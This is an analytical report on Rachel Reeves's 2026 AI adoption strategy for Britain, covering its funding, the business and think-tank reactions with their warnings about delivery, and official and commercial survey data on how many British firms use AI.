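# Industry response to Rachel Reeves's AI growth strategy and the warnings about delivery

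## What Reeves promised in March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister), set out a strategy for using artificial intelligence (AI) to raise economic growth. In her *Mais Lecture 2026* she said she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. A business counts as having adopted AI if it uses at least one AI technology. The same day the government announced £2.5bn for AI and quantum computing. Business broadly welcomed the plan, but several of the executives quoted in City AM's *Reeves AI push risks outpacing delivery, industry warns* doubted that the conditions for delivering it were in place. Reeves left office in July 2026, and her successor, John Healey, took over the strategy.

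### The lecture and the productivity problem

The Mais lecture is an annual address at Bayes Business School in London. It began in 1978 and honours Lord Mais, a former Lord Mayor of the City of London, the capital's financial district. The school's *Mais Lecture Series* lists Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Mark Carney among past speakers. Reeves first gave the lecture in 2024, while in opposition, and was the first person to give it twice, according to the school's report *Chancellor unveils new approach to regions, Europe and AI at Bayes*.

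Her subject both times was productivity, which is economic output per hour worked. Over long periods, its growth determines how fast pay and tax revenue can rise. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* puts average British productivity growth at 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% in the decade after it. Output per hour doubles in about 32 years at the earlier rate and in nearly 140 years at the later one.

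The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts behind each Budget, had also become less hopeful about a recovery. In November 2025 it cut its estimate of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*. The new forecast started at 0.7% in 2026 and reached only 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The economy then did not grow in January 2026. Nation.Cymru's *Reeves to pledge 'fastest AI adoption in G7'* (2026) reported that figure alongside extracts of the speech released in advance.

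Reeves said Britain had suffered the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth of any G7 economy, and she blamed low investment. Newer statistics make Britain's record look better against the rest of the G7. In November 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed how it counts hours worked, and it now starts from people's usual hours and adjusts for leave, sickness and overtime. On the new measure, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 average, compared with 3.4% on the old one. Britain's productivity growth since 1997 now ranks second in the G7, behind the US, and it also ranked second over the decade to 2017. Reeves's claim could still be right, since a country's productivity growth can slow sharply from a fast pace and remain faster than other countries', and the ONS urges some caution about international comparisons.

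A good productivity figure in 2026 is weak evidence that an AI strategy is working. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* points out that output per hour can rise simply because hours stop growing, which doesn't show that firms have become more capable. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%, so about a fifth of that year's 2.5% productivity gain came from people working fewer hours.

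### Why AI was one of three choices

Reeves's remedy was an "active and strategic state" that invests alongside business in fields it chooses. She named three "big choices" for the coming decade. One was regional growth, backed by £2.3bn for new City Investment Funds and a promised plan to give regional leaders a share of national taxes. Another was closer alignment with EU rules, to undo some of the economic damage she attributed to Brexit. The third was AI and innovation.

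Reeves argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that can change work in almost every industry, as electricity did. She also called it an "invention in the very method of invention", meaning that if AI speeds up research, other improvements may arrive faster. She thought Britain was well placed, with AI start-ups that had raised £6bn in venture capital the year before.

It is less clear that AI addresses the problem she had diagnosed. Sophie Hale of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, thought the three priorities were sensible but not the most direct response to low investment. In *Growth Mais-day*, Hale (2026) found little new in the lecture on raising private investment, and noted that British business investment in software had grown at half the American rate between 2017–19 and 2021–23. Given that record, British firms seem unlikely to lead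 the world in buying AI.

### The four parts of the strategy

The strategy began with compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Reeves wanted only enough capacity to protect sensitive data, withstand shocks from abroad and support British users without depending too heavily on other countries. She said data centres were not an end in themselves, and she set no new target for building them.

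Reeves's next aim was to compete where Britain is strong. She accepted that the country could not own every layer of the technology and chose AI applications, chip design and cyber security as fields in which it could win. Most of her specific measures served this aim. The Sovereign AI Fund would back British AI companies with money and compute. Government departments would be early customers for new British products, and ministers would limit non-compete clauses, which stop staff from moving to a rival. She also promised legislation for Growth Labs, in which the government could change rules temporarily so that firms could test new technology.

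Adoption, the third part, included the headline pledge, but the measures under it were thinner. Reeves cited the existing AI for Science Strategy, funding for adoption in the AI Growth Zones of North Wales and Lanarkshire (areas the government has picked for data centres, with help on planning and power), and the use of AI in hospitals, schools and social care. She also announced an AI Adoption Summit for business leaders later in the year. The list included nothing that an ordinary firm outside those zones, such as an accountancy practice in Norwich, could apply for.

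Reeves called the last part, jobs and skills, the most important. The government hoped to train as many as ten million workers through its AI Skills Boost campaign and had committed £27m to help employers fill or create technology jobs. A new AI Economics Institute would track AI's effects on productivity and employment.

### Where the £2.5bn goes

The Treasury's announcement, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'*, confirms the split reported in the press, with £500m going to the Sovereign AI Fund and £2bn to quantum technology, including up to £1bn to buy quantum computers. Four-fifths of the money that ministers presented as a boost for AI and quantum therefore goes to quantum, a different technology. Quantum computers use the behaviour of atomic and subatomic particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can, and businesses do not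 need them to use today's AI.

| Part of the £2.5bn | Amount | What it pays for | New in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | Investment, compute and other support for British AI companies | No |
| Quantum research and development | Over £1bn, across four years | Technology development, skills and facilities | No |
| Quantum computer purchases | Up to £1bn | Large machines, due by the early 2030s | Yes |

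Less than half of the money was new. Schomberg (2026) reported for Reuters, in *UK's Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*, that the government had already announced £1bn of the quantum spending and that the AI fund dated from the previous year. Earlier documents support this. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* recorded "up to £500 million" for a Sovereign AI Unit in June 2025. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, allocated £1,013m to quantum technologies for the four years to 2029–30 in its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published in December 2025. The same plans allocated £1,584m to AI, so the headline figure did not cover all public spending on AI.

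The new £1bn will also take the longest to arrive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led AI policy until the government abolished it in July 2026, ran the quantum programme and promised machines by the early 2030s in *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* (2026). The opening competition offers companies up to £14m each to build and test prototypes, and Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* puts the purchase of large machines "beyond 2030".

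None of the £2.5bn pays ordinary firms to adopt AI. The Sovereign AI Fund supports companies that build AI, which may help other firms indirectly by giving them better products to buy. The quantum money is a separate, much longer-term investment that might raise productivity. Kendall (2026), then the technology secretary, cited an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics of a gain of up to 7% by 2045. The £27m for technology jobs is not part of the £2.5bn and equals about 1% of it.

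Without a subsidy, the adoption pledge depends almost entirely on training, advice, regulation and firms' willingness to spend their own money. The lack of a subsidy is not a serious flaw in itself, because businesses usually pay for software that earns back its cost, and a grant to a firm that would have bought the software anyway achieves little.

### What the government can be held to

The adoption pledge had no date or measure, and Hale judged it neither clear nor realistic given the American lead. Other promises are easier to check. Reeves reported on several of them three months later in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, and the University of Cambridge's *ProQure* gives the closing date for the quantum competition.

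| Commitment | Timing given in March 2026 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest AI adoption in the G7 | None | Reeves repeated the aim, still without a date |
| Start the Sovereign AI Fund | April 2026 | Running, with three equity investments and compute for six companies |
| Hold an AI Adoption Summit | Later in 2026 | Took place in June |
| Set up an AI Economics Institute | None | Launched, with the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson to chair it |
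| Legislate for Growth Labs | "Soon" | Bill promised for the autumn; an advisory lab began work |
| Train up to ten million workers | None in the lecture | No progress figure in Reeves's summit speech |
| Open the quantum competition | Late March 2026 | Applications closed on 29 May |
| Spend over £1bn on quantum research and development | Over four years | First financial year under way |
| Put large quantum computers to work | By the early 2030s | Not yet due |

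By June, the government had kept most of the promises with a near date. These were also the easy ones, since ministers can hold a summit or open a fund without any business changing how it works. In the week of the lecture, Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government, a think tank on how government works, had warned in *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic* that setting up an institute or a fund for some purpose does not ensure that the purpose is met. He called the wider growth strategy "perfectly standard and serviceable" and said the difficulty lay in delivering it. The legislation for Growth Labs is a harder test, because it needs parliamentary time and would change what firms can legally do.

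### From a promise to economic growth

The strategy will make Britain richer only if several conditions are met. Data centres need electricity before they can supply compute. Firms need staff who know what to do with AI, managers willing to reorganise work around it, and rules clear enough that they can use it without feeling they are taking a legal risk. Companies that build AI need finance to grow, and they need to find it in Britain if they are to grow there. A delivery gap is any one of these conditions that is missing. Some gaps matter more than others. A shortage of domestic compute need not stop adoption, because British firms can use AI models that run in foreign data centres, but a workforce that cannot use the tools will stop it.

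The next stage is use inside firms, where a high adoption rate can mislead. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and spends four of them drafting reports. If AI halves the drafting time, the same work takes 38 hours and output per hour rises by about 5%. If the employee then needs an hour to check what the AI wrote, the gain drops to about 2.6%. And if only a fifth of the workforce uses AI in this way, the one-off gain across the economy is roughly 0.5%. Firms surveyed on whether they use AI would give the same answer in all three cases. The cases differ partly in the depth of adoption, meaning how much of a firm's work and staff AI reaches, and partly in how well the tools perform.

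Higher productivity also does not guarantee economic growth, because total output depends on both output per hour and the number of hours people work. Output grows if firms use the time they save to serve more customers, but it may not if they cut jobs and the workers find no other work. In June 2026 the prospectus of the government's new institute, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), described AI as widely expected to raise productivity, but said that "evidence of firm-level or aggregate effects remains limited".

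## Who welcomed the plan and what they warned about

Almost every business group that responded to the lecture liked its direction but added a condition. The conditions tend to reflect the speaker's line of work. City AM quoted the heads of an IT services firm, a financial app and HP's northern European business, along with two lobbyists for technology companies. None of the five runs the sort of business whose use of AI the adoption pledge depends on, such as a haulage firm or a letting agency.

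City AM also published its report before Reeves spoke. It wrote that she "will pledge" the fastest adoption in the G7, so the people it quoted were presumably reacting to what the Treasury had released in advance. The lecture covered some of what they had said was missing.

### The five people City AM quoted

Richard Thompson, chief executive of ANS, said the funding "signals serious intent". He warned that adopting AI quickly "without the right foundations carries real risks". He wanted skills, infrastructure and guidance to go with the money so that organisations could use AI securely.

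ANS earns money from those foundations by setting up and managing Microsoft software for other organisations. It won Microsoft's award for UK partner of the year in 2025. Six days after the lecture, Milburn (2026), in *ANS secures Microsoft Frontier partner designation*, reported a further Microsoft award and described the company's business as "secure, governed, and scalable adoption" of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Thompson may well be right, since a firm that installs AI sees more botched installations than most, but organisations that take the warning seriously are also likely customers for ANS.

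Neil Sawyer, HP's managing director for northern Europe, called the focus on adoption "a welcome signal" and said the gains would depend on giving workers "the right tools and training". HP sells computers, so some of those tools are its own. Woodburn reported in *GenAI, Windows 11 and Poly ‘create great springboard for partners’* that when Sawyer took charge of HP's British business, he presented generative AI and the move to Windows 11 as sales opportunities for the firms that resell HP's machines. HP's own research supports his point about training better than his point about tools. In a survey covered in News in the Channel's *HP*, more than a quarter of senior decision-makers said their business had no formal AI strategy, and the common obstacles were worries about data security, a lack of in-house expertise and difficulty proving a return.

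City AM also cited a survey by UnlikelyAI, which found that employees spend almost as long checking AI's output as using it. UnlikelyAI, too, has a relevant product to sell. Its founder told TechRound that its models, unlike ordinary chatbots, can explain every decision they make.

Barney Hussey-Yeo, chief executive of Cleo, said Britain had plenty of ideas, talent and early-stage capital but lost companies as they grew, because founders who want to sell shares to the public "look abroad". He said the London Stock Exchange "isn't fit for purpose" and that Britain needed to align venture capital, pension funds, public money and listing rules.

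Cleo makes an AI assistant for personal finance. It puts its annual recurring revenue above $300m and has more than 500 staff in London, New York and San Francisco, so its founder, Hussey-Yeo, has a direct interest in where a company of that size can raise money. He had also said much of this before in City AM's *Wall Street ‘mocks’ idea of London listing, fintech boss says*, where he urged Reeves to use a Budget to help the London market and described a senior banker laughing at the idea of Cleo listing there.

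In the lecture, Reeves pointed to reformed listing rules, an overhaul of tax incentives and changes meant to move money from pension funds and savings accounts into growing companies. These would probably not have satisfied Hussey-Yeo, who said in City AM's *‘It’s risky to be in the UK’* that London needed "really fundamental reforms" and suggested merging its exchange with an American one. His complaint matters much more for Reeves's aim of building AI companies in Britain than for AI adoption, because a British accountant can use software from a company listed in New York.

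The last two speakers in the report, Vinous Ali and Antony Walker, issued a joint statement calling for a "pro-innovation framework" that at least keeps pace with Britain's competitors. Ali is deputy executive director of Startup Coalition, which lobbies for start-ups and fast-growing young companies. Walker is deputy chief executive of techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The two are not wholly independent of each other, since Ali used to lead techUK's work on domestic policy, according to Praetura's *Get to know Startup Coalition*.

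Ali and Walker's words come from their joint opinion article in City AM, *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI*, which is about how far copyright law should let AI developers use other people's work. They wrote it for the day ministers were due to update Parliament on that question, not in response to the lecture. In the news report, the same sentences read like a complaint about British AI rules in general.

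Two days after the lecture, Walker connected copyright to Reeves's strategy in techUK's *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026), arguing that leading the G7 in adoption "requires a clear and enabling framework for AI innovation". According to techUK, the government had by then "effectively parked" its discussion of the main copyright issue.

### Energy, which City AM left out

City AM's report does not discuss energy, although the paper had covered the subject two months earlier. Its article *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* quoted Ben Pritchard, the head of a company that supplies power equipment for data centres, who blamed slow progress largely on "constraints around power availability".

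In techUK's response to the lecture, *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026), Walker welcomed the £2.5bn and called the plan "a significant step forward". But he warned that Britain could lead only with "better alignment between energy policy and its technology ambitions" and a practical approach to copyright.

Manufacturers also put energy first, but for a different reason. Make UK (2026), which represents them, welcomed the lecture but found limited new detail in it, and said the "overwhelming priority" was to bring energy prices down. techUK wants energy policy to suit the technology industry, while Make UK wants factories to pay less for the energy they already use, a demand that does not depend on AI. Both could be right, but their remedies could conflict because a new data centre and an expanding factory may need the same grid connection.

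Reeves conceded in the lecture that British businesses pay some of the highest energy bills in Europe, and she promised a bigger discount for some of them from April and a further scheme from 2027. When Healey gave his own growth speech in September, Make UK (2026) replied that industrial energy costs were still among the highest in the world.

### Costs, trust and delivery

The CBI (2026), which lobbies for businesses across the economy, called the lecture's priorities "a coherent set of next steps". Its policy chief, John Foster, said firms want to grow but "lack the headroom to invest in skills, trade support, and technology" because the cost of doing business is so high. Even a firm with trained staff, clear rules and a good product available can still put off buying because wages and energy have used up its budget.

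The Institute of Directors (IoD) supported that account. Its chief economist, Anna Leach, said members mainly blamed higher employment costs and uncertainty for holding back their investment. Nothing in the AI part of the lecture would fix either problem.

The IoD also made the most detailed criticism of the AI strategy of any business group. Erin Young, its head of technology policy, welcomed the G7 ambition but said AI "cannot be treated as a universal solution to productivity challenges". Young described policy as fragmented, with little coordination across technology, finance, energy and skills, and said support for firms that want to adopt technology was often hard to navigate and too small to offset the risk and cost. This criticism comes closest to identifying the weakness in the announcement, which offered little to ordinary firms.

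The British Chambers of Commerce was warmer. Its director general, Shevaun Haviland, said in Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce's *Chancellor ‘Backing The Right Horses’* (2026) that people should applaud the aim of becoming the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, but that businesses "now need concrete steps on delivery".

Two weeks before the lecture, after Reeves's Spring Statement, the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) made its main complaint, that she had done little about the "cost stack" facing 5.7 million small businesses and self-employed people, according to OT (2026), a magazine for optometrists. The FSB set out its views on AI in evidence to MPs in June and in a July report, *The Confidence Code*. Business News Wales' *UK Government's AI Reset 'Must Build Trust Among Small Firms'* (2026) described trust as a central theme of the report. National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing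 small businesses from adding £42bn* reported that 92% of small firms had concerns about the risks of AI, up from 73% in 2023, even though more of them were using it.

Paul Wilson, the FSB's policy director, told MPs about a fashion business that wanted to use AI to design T-shirts but backed off because it could not tell whether it, the customer or the AI company would own the design (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He added that firms using AI were more likely than non-users to think that it gives inaccurate answers. If so, the distrust comes at least partly from experience, and a publicity campaign is unlikely to remove it.

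Dave Sellick, who runs an accountancy firm that works with about 50 small businesses, spoke at the same hearing. He uses AI heavily himself, but told the committee he was "not seeing a quantifiable ROI on the front line yet", meaning a measurable return on the money spent. He wanted small firms to move their accounts online first, a step none of City AM's speakers mentioned, because AI can do little with records that are on paper or badly organised.

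Ali also gave evidence, and described what failed delivery might look like. Reeves had said in March that public contracts should be "a launchpad for scale-ups — not a cheque for global incumbents". In June, Ali said the government still preferred large suppliers, partly because officials saw start-ups as risky. Three months is too short to change how departments buy, and Startup Coalition's members want the contracts, but anyone can check the complaint against the list of suppliers that win them.

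Calls for delivery continued after Reeves left. In August, the CBI's *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth* (2026), written with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, concluded that strategy and invention were no longer Britain's AI problem. The CBI asked for a temporary group, backed by a minister, to remove obstacles and hold government and business to account. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the report and said the government still wanted Britain to lead the G7 in adopting AI.

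### Think tanks and academics

Researchers with no commercial interest in the plan reached some of the same conclusions. Wilkes thought the strategy was adequate and the problem was delivery. He argued that the government roughly knew what to do but avoided the choices that would lose it support. He praised what sounded like a "holistic plan" for AI but thought it was too early to give a verdict.

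Wilkes most sharply criticised Reeves's promise that every part of the AI strategy would aim to give people a share in the gains. He asked readers to imagine a Labour politician of the early 2000s saying that about the internet. He thought that if the government tried to shield people from every disruption, it would slow the spread of the technology it wanted to encourage.

Hale, at the Resolution Foundation, thought the G7 pledge unrealistic, though business groups had applauded it. A lobby group can welcome an ambition without risk, and it would gain little by telling the chancellor that she will miss it. Hale also noted that the government's eight priority sectors make up over a third of the economy, which is too large a share to count as setting priorities, and that the lecture had little on tax. She agreed with Reeves that spreading technology widely matters as much as inventing it.

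The academic paper *A critical appraisal of Labour's AI agenda* lists computing capacity, energy, data quality, skills and the slow spread of technology between firms as constraints on delivery. It blames nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", a stream of small initiatives that scattered responsibility across institutions. This matches the IoD's complaint about fragmented policy and makes that complaint harder to dismiss as lobbying.

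### Those who rejected the premise

A smaller group of critics doubted that the government should be doing this at all. *Does Rachel Reeves know anything about AI?* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) saw no clear need for public money when private investors were already pouring it into AI, and favoured lower taxes and lighter employment law instead. Reeves's own figures give this some support, since the £500m Sovereign AI Fund is about a twelfth of the £6bn in venture capital that British AI start-ups had raised the year before. Hussey-Yeo also thought early-stage capital was plentiful, but wanted public funding to help companies that had outgrown it. Whether the fund is wasteful therefore depends on which companies it backs. The objection hardly applies to the £2bn for quantum technology.

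The same writer asked why the number of civil servants was still rising if AI was so useful, citing an increase of 5,410 administrative staff, or 1%, in a year. This is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because ministers can give the civil service more work, and a department can save time with AI and still hire. The writer also said that AI needs cheap and reliable electricity as much as a chemical works does, which is close to what techUK said.

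The left worried about jobs. Morning Star's *Reeves banks on AI despite jobs fears*, also published before the speech, quoted the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson. He said that if AI lets a company hire six or seven people instead of ten, the others will have new opportunities, but the paper noted that he did not say where those would be.

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, thinks AI could transform the economy but could also destroy jobs and "deskill a generation of workers". It does not oppose the technology, but it wants staff to have a say in how employers use it. In polling the TUC released with its AI strategy, half the public worried about what AI would do to their job. When the government announced help for young jobseekers in June, the TUC called the plans "tentative first steps", according to *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*. The unions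 want more protection from disruption, while Wilkes fears that too much protection will slow adoption.

Wilson told MPs that the FSB's evidence did not show small firms using AI to displace jobs at a high rate. He added that some firms had cut staff to save money and then used AI to fill the gap. Those jobs are still lost, though the owners may see this as coping with high wage costs.

### How much the quotations prove

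A quotation in a news report is good evidence that a person holds a view and will defend it in public, and it can alert readers to a problem that someone in the trade has seen first-hand. It cannot show how many businesses agree or which problem is the most serious. Companies with something to sell have a reason to offer journalists a comment, and firms with no interest in AI rarely do. Williams (2026), in *UK unveils GBP £2.5bn push for AI & quantum growth*, quoted an executive at Iron Mountain, an information storage and management company, who welcomed the plan and advised growing companies to find "trusted partners" for data centres and information management.

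Surveys are better than a few quotations for counting opinions, although the same organisations often pay for them. The day before the lecture, techUK published polling in which 62% of businesses outside the technology sector called adopting technologies such as AI a key priority. That figure measures intentions and does not show whether those firms have the money or staff to act on them.

Manufacturers, technology companies, company directors and a hostile columnist all complained about energy. Their agreement deserves more weight because they have different interests and few of them would gain from the same remedy. The agreement on delivery deserves less, because nobody opposes delivery and few of the speakers said what would count as failure.

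| Warning | Who made it | What would show it to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Firms lack the skills and guidance to use AI well | Thompson, Sawyer | Firms buy AI but gain little from it, and similar firms that train their staff gain more |
| Checking AI's output uses up the time it saves | UnlikelyAI | Measured savings mostly vanish once checking time counts |
| Growing AI companies will leave Britain | Hussey-Yeo | Successful companies list or move abroad for reasons that British policy could change |
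| Copyright rules put British AI companies at a disadvantage | Ali, Walker | Developers move work to countries with looser rules, and British users lose out |
| Energy policy does not match the technology plans | techUK | Data centres with money and planning permission still wait for power |
| High costs leave firms unable to invest in AI | CBI, IoD | Firms that want AI name cost as the main reason for not buying it |
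| Small firms do not trust AI enough to use it fully | FSB | Firms limit their use because of errors or legal doubts, and use more once they get assurance |
| Support is fragmented and hard to use | IoD | Few eligible firms find or complete the government's schemes |
| Announcements will not lead to results | British Chambers of Commerce, Wilkes | Institutes and funds open on time, but firms' behaviour does not change |
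| The G7 target is unrealistic | Hale | Britain's adoption grows more slowly than a rival's on a comparable measure |
| Public money for AI is unnecessary | The Spectator Australia | Companies the fund backs could have raised the same money privately |
| AI will destroy jobs | Morning Star, TUC | Employment falls in the work AI can do, and the people affected do not find other jobs |

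## How widely British firms use AI, and what "fastest in the G7" means

Two official surveys in 2026 found that about a third of British businesses use AI and that the share was rising quickly. Most of those businesses use it lightly. Ministers announced a target for Britain to be the fastest adopter in the G7 without defining "fastest", and whether Britain is a contender depends on the definition.

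### A target without a measure

Three months after the lecture, the government replied to the AI Champions, the industry figures it had appointed to write adoption plans for priority sectors. In her foreword to the UK Government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), Kendall repeated the ambition to make Britain "the fastest AI adopter in the G7", but the document still gave no measure or deadline for it.

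The government said the share of British businesses using AI was comparable with that in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. It also said Britain ranked in the top 10 to 15 countries for use by individuals, according to the AI companies Anthropic and Microsoft. None of its evidence about Britain's position showed how fast adoption was growing. The government argued that the real gains would come from "deep adoption", which means redesigning how a business works around AI. It said many firms were still using AI for existing tasks such as drafting emails.

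"Fastest" could mean the highest share of firms using AI, the quickest rise in that share, or the deepest use, and these measures can rank countries differently. Suppose the share of firms using AI rises over a year from 46% to 50% in one country and from 15% to 30% in another. The first country still has the higher share, but adoption is rising faster in the second. If one in ten adopters uses AI extensively in the first country and one in five does in the second, extensive users make up 5% of all firms in the first and 6% in the second, so the second also leads on depth.

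The choice of measure also affects policy. A government that wants a high share of firms using AI could persuade businesses such as letting agents to open free chatbot accounts, which would do little for productivity. If it wants deeper use, it has to help firms that already use AI do more with it, which might barely change the share of firms using it. A target based on the quickest rise favours countries that start late, because they have the most room to grow.

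### Many adopters, little depth

In July 2026 the ONS brought together almost three years of results from its voluntary, fortnightly Business Insights and Conditions Survey. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The average number of AI technologies per adopter rose much less, from about 1.4 to 1.6.

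Multiplying the share of firms that use AI by the average number of AI technologies each adopter uses gives the number in use per 100 firms, which rose from about 17 to 56. It would have reached 49 if the average had stayed at 1.4. About four-fifths of the increase therefore came from more firms adopting AI, and the rest from adopters using more kinds of it.

The average probably understates how far early adopters have gone, since newcomers tend to start with one tool and so lower the average. Counting technologies also doesn't show how widely each one is used within a firm. A business where one manager uses a chatbot counts the same as one where everybody does. In June the ONS therefore began asking firms directly how extensively they use AI. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more staff said they used it extensively, which is 3.5% of all firms of that size.

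The ONS also asked how many employees use AI in their daily work, and 15% of businesses with ten or more staff said that more than half did. The ONS's wording does not make clear whether this is 15% of all such businesses or only of those using AI. If it is 15% of all of them, then most staff use AI at over two-fifths of the businesses that have adopted it, and use looks much deeper than the 10% figure implies. The ONS treats the answers to both new questions as early indications.

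Small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI, but those that do are more likely to use it extensively. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 28% use AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. But 17% of the small adopters use it extensively, against 9% of the large ones, partly because a firm of four people can change how everyone works in an afternoon. Extensive users therefore make up similar shares of all firms in each group, about 4.8% of the smallest and 4.4% of the largest. Large businesses were also much more likely to say they did not know how extensively they used AI, so the figure for their extensive use may be too low.

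Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were the most common kind of AI, used by 18% of firms with ten or more staff. Tools for creating images and other visual content followed at 16%, then machine learning for data processing at 12%. Only 2% used AI in robotics. The share of firms using any AI ranged from 58% in information and communication to 13% in construction.

Around 60% of businesses said they used AI to improve their operations. Fewer used it to develop new products or enter new markets, although small firms were more likely to do so than large ones. This fits the government's description of AI as mostly an aid to existing work. Many firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality rely on free software, which has no market price, and the ONS is still working out how to count it in GDP.

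So far, few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. Of those using it to improve operations, 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase. But over half of the businesses using AI for visual content said it had affected creative or design roles.

In June, 41% of firms with ten or more staff told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. A lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, and regulation was among the less common ones. Cost was a barrier for between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size, which seems to weaken the CBI's argument that high costs leave firms unable to invest in technology. But the ONS excluded firms that had not tried to use AI from this breakdown, and those may be the firms that cost deters.

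The survey also excludes finance and insurance, agriculture and the public sector, and only about 27% of businesses responded in the June round. Leaving out finance probably makes the 35% figure too low for the whole economy, since earlier government research found that finance was among the heavier users of AI.

### The government's own survey

The other official source is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October. Interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses, then spoke to 50 of the firms at greater length. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported the main result, that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. In real estate the figure was 45%.

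Sampling error cannot explain a doubling. With about 3,500 interviews, it would usually move a result by less than two percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. The speed of the change is still odd, given how few businesses had been planning to adopt AI. The baseline survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, covered 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. According to Technopolis, one of the two companies that did the work, 5% were planning to adopt AI and 80% were neither using it nor planning to.

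If every business with a plan to adopt AI had carried it out, adoption would have reached 21%. At least another 11 percentage points must have come from firms that had no plans a year earlier, or from firms that had been using AI without thinking of it as AI. Both are plausible, because a business can start using a free chatbot without any real decision, and software companies keep adding AI features to products their customers already have.

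The government's figure of 32% is close to the ONS's results, although one survey was done by telephone and the other was a voluntary questionnaire. The ONS's 35% excludes businesses with fewer than ten employees, which make up a large share of all firms. Including them would lower it towards the 28% that the ONS found in that group. The best available estimate is therefore that about three in ten British businesses were using AI in the first half of 2026.

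Neither survey can show whether Reeves's strategy worked. The government's interviews ran from 7 January to 21 April 2026. About two-thirds of that period came before her speech on 17 March, and the rest came within five weeks of it. The ONS collected its latest answers in the second half of June, one week after the AI Adoption Summit. Adoption had already doubled in a year without the strategy, so a further rise in 2027 will count as a success for the policy only if it is larger than it would have been otherwise.

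The department also asked adopters by telephone about operating costs and productivity. The answers can show whether managers are pleased with AI, but they do not measure output per hour. A manager may think the firm is more productive because its staff write faster, even if it sells no more with the same number of people working the same hours.

Firms report barriers to using AI at much higher rates in the government's research than in the ONS's. In the 2025 round of the government's research, 71% of firms said they had not identified a use for AI, and 60% cited limited skills and expertise. The ONS asks what has held a business back in the past three months, and a firm that has never seen a use for AI may not feel that anything has. For such firms, having no reason to spend money on AI is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. The department's 2026 case studies cover ordinary businesses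 of this sort, including a coach company, a hotel and a small fashion retailer.

### Why other surveys say 71% or 88%

Several other surveys report far more AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives in four countries, found that 71% of British firms use at least one AI technology. The ONS itself cites this figure.

One reason for the higher figure is that the executives' survey gives large employers more weight. If one firm with 900 staff uses AI and nine firms with ten staff each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work for a firm that does. The real effect is much smaller than in this example. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American result from the same project falls from 78% to 69% without the weights.

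They suggested two further reasons. Large firms appear to be over-represented, at least in the American sample, where about 30% of firms have 100 or more employees, compared with roughly 2% of all American firms. The executives also answered a question about their own use of AI before one about their company's. An executive who has just described using a chatbot at work may count the company as a user, even if nobody else there uses one.

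Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reported that 88% of the small British businesses surveyed by Intuit used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025. Because the figure is for small businesses, too many large firms in the sample cannot explain why it is so high. Intuit makes QuickBooks, an accounting program for small firms, and it gains if its customers believe their competitors already use AI.

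Surveys with commercial sponsors can also report low figures. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* covered a survey in which 21% of small firms used AI regularly and 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. Enterprise Nation, which supports small businesses, published the survey with Google, Dell, Square and Sage, which competes with Intuit in accounting software. The fieldwork took place in May 2026, so a gap of a few months cannot explain the difference between 21% and 88%.

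More probably, the two surveys reached different kinds of business or used different meanings of "regularly". The Enterprise Nation result has better support. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* describes a sample of 1,320 decision-makers, representative by region, sector and business size, and its result is much nearer to the official figure for small firms. The result is also below the ONS's 28%, as it should be, because regular use is a stricter test than any use at all.

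The British Chambers of Commerce's estimate falls between these extremes. Its research with Atos, an IT services company, found that 54% of firms were using AI, up from 35% in 2025 and 23% in 2023. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reported the findings two days after the lecture. The 54% figure is well above the official one, perhaps because firms interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. The trend is more useful, since this bias may stay much the same from year to year.

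| Survey | Who answered | What counted | British result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation, May 2026 | Decision-makers at firms with fewer than 250 staff | Regular use | 21% |
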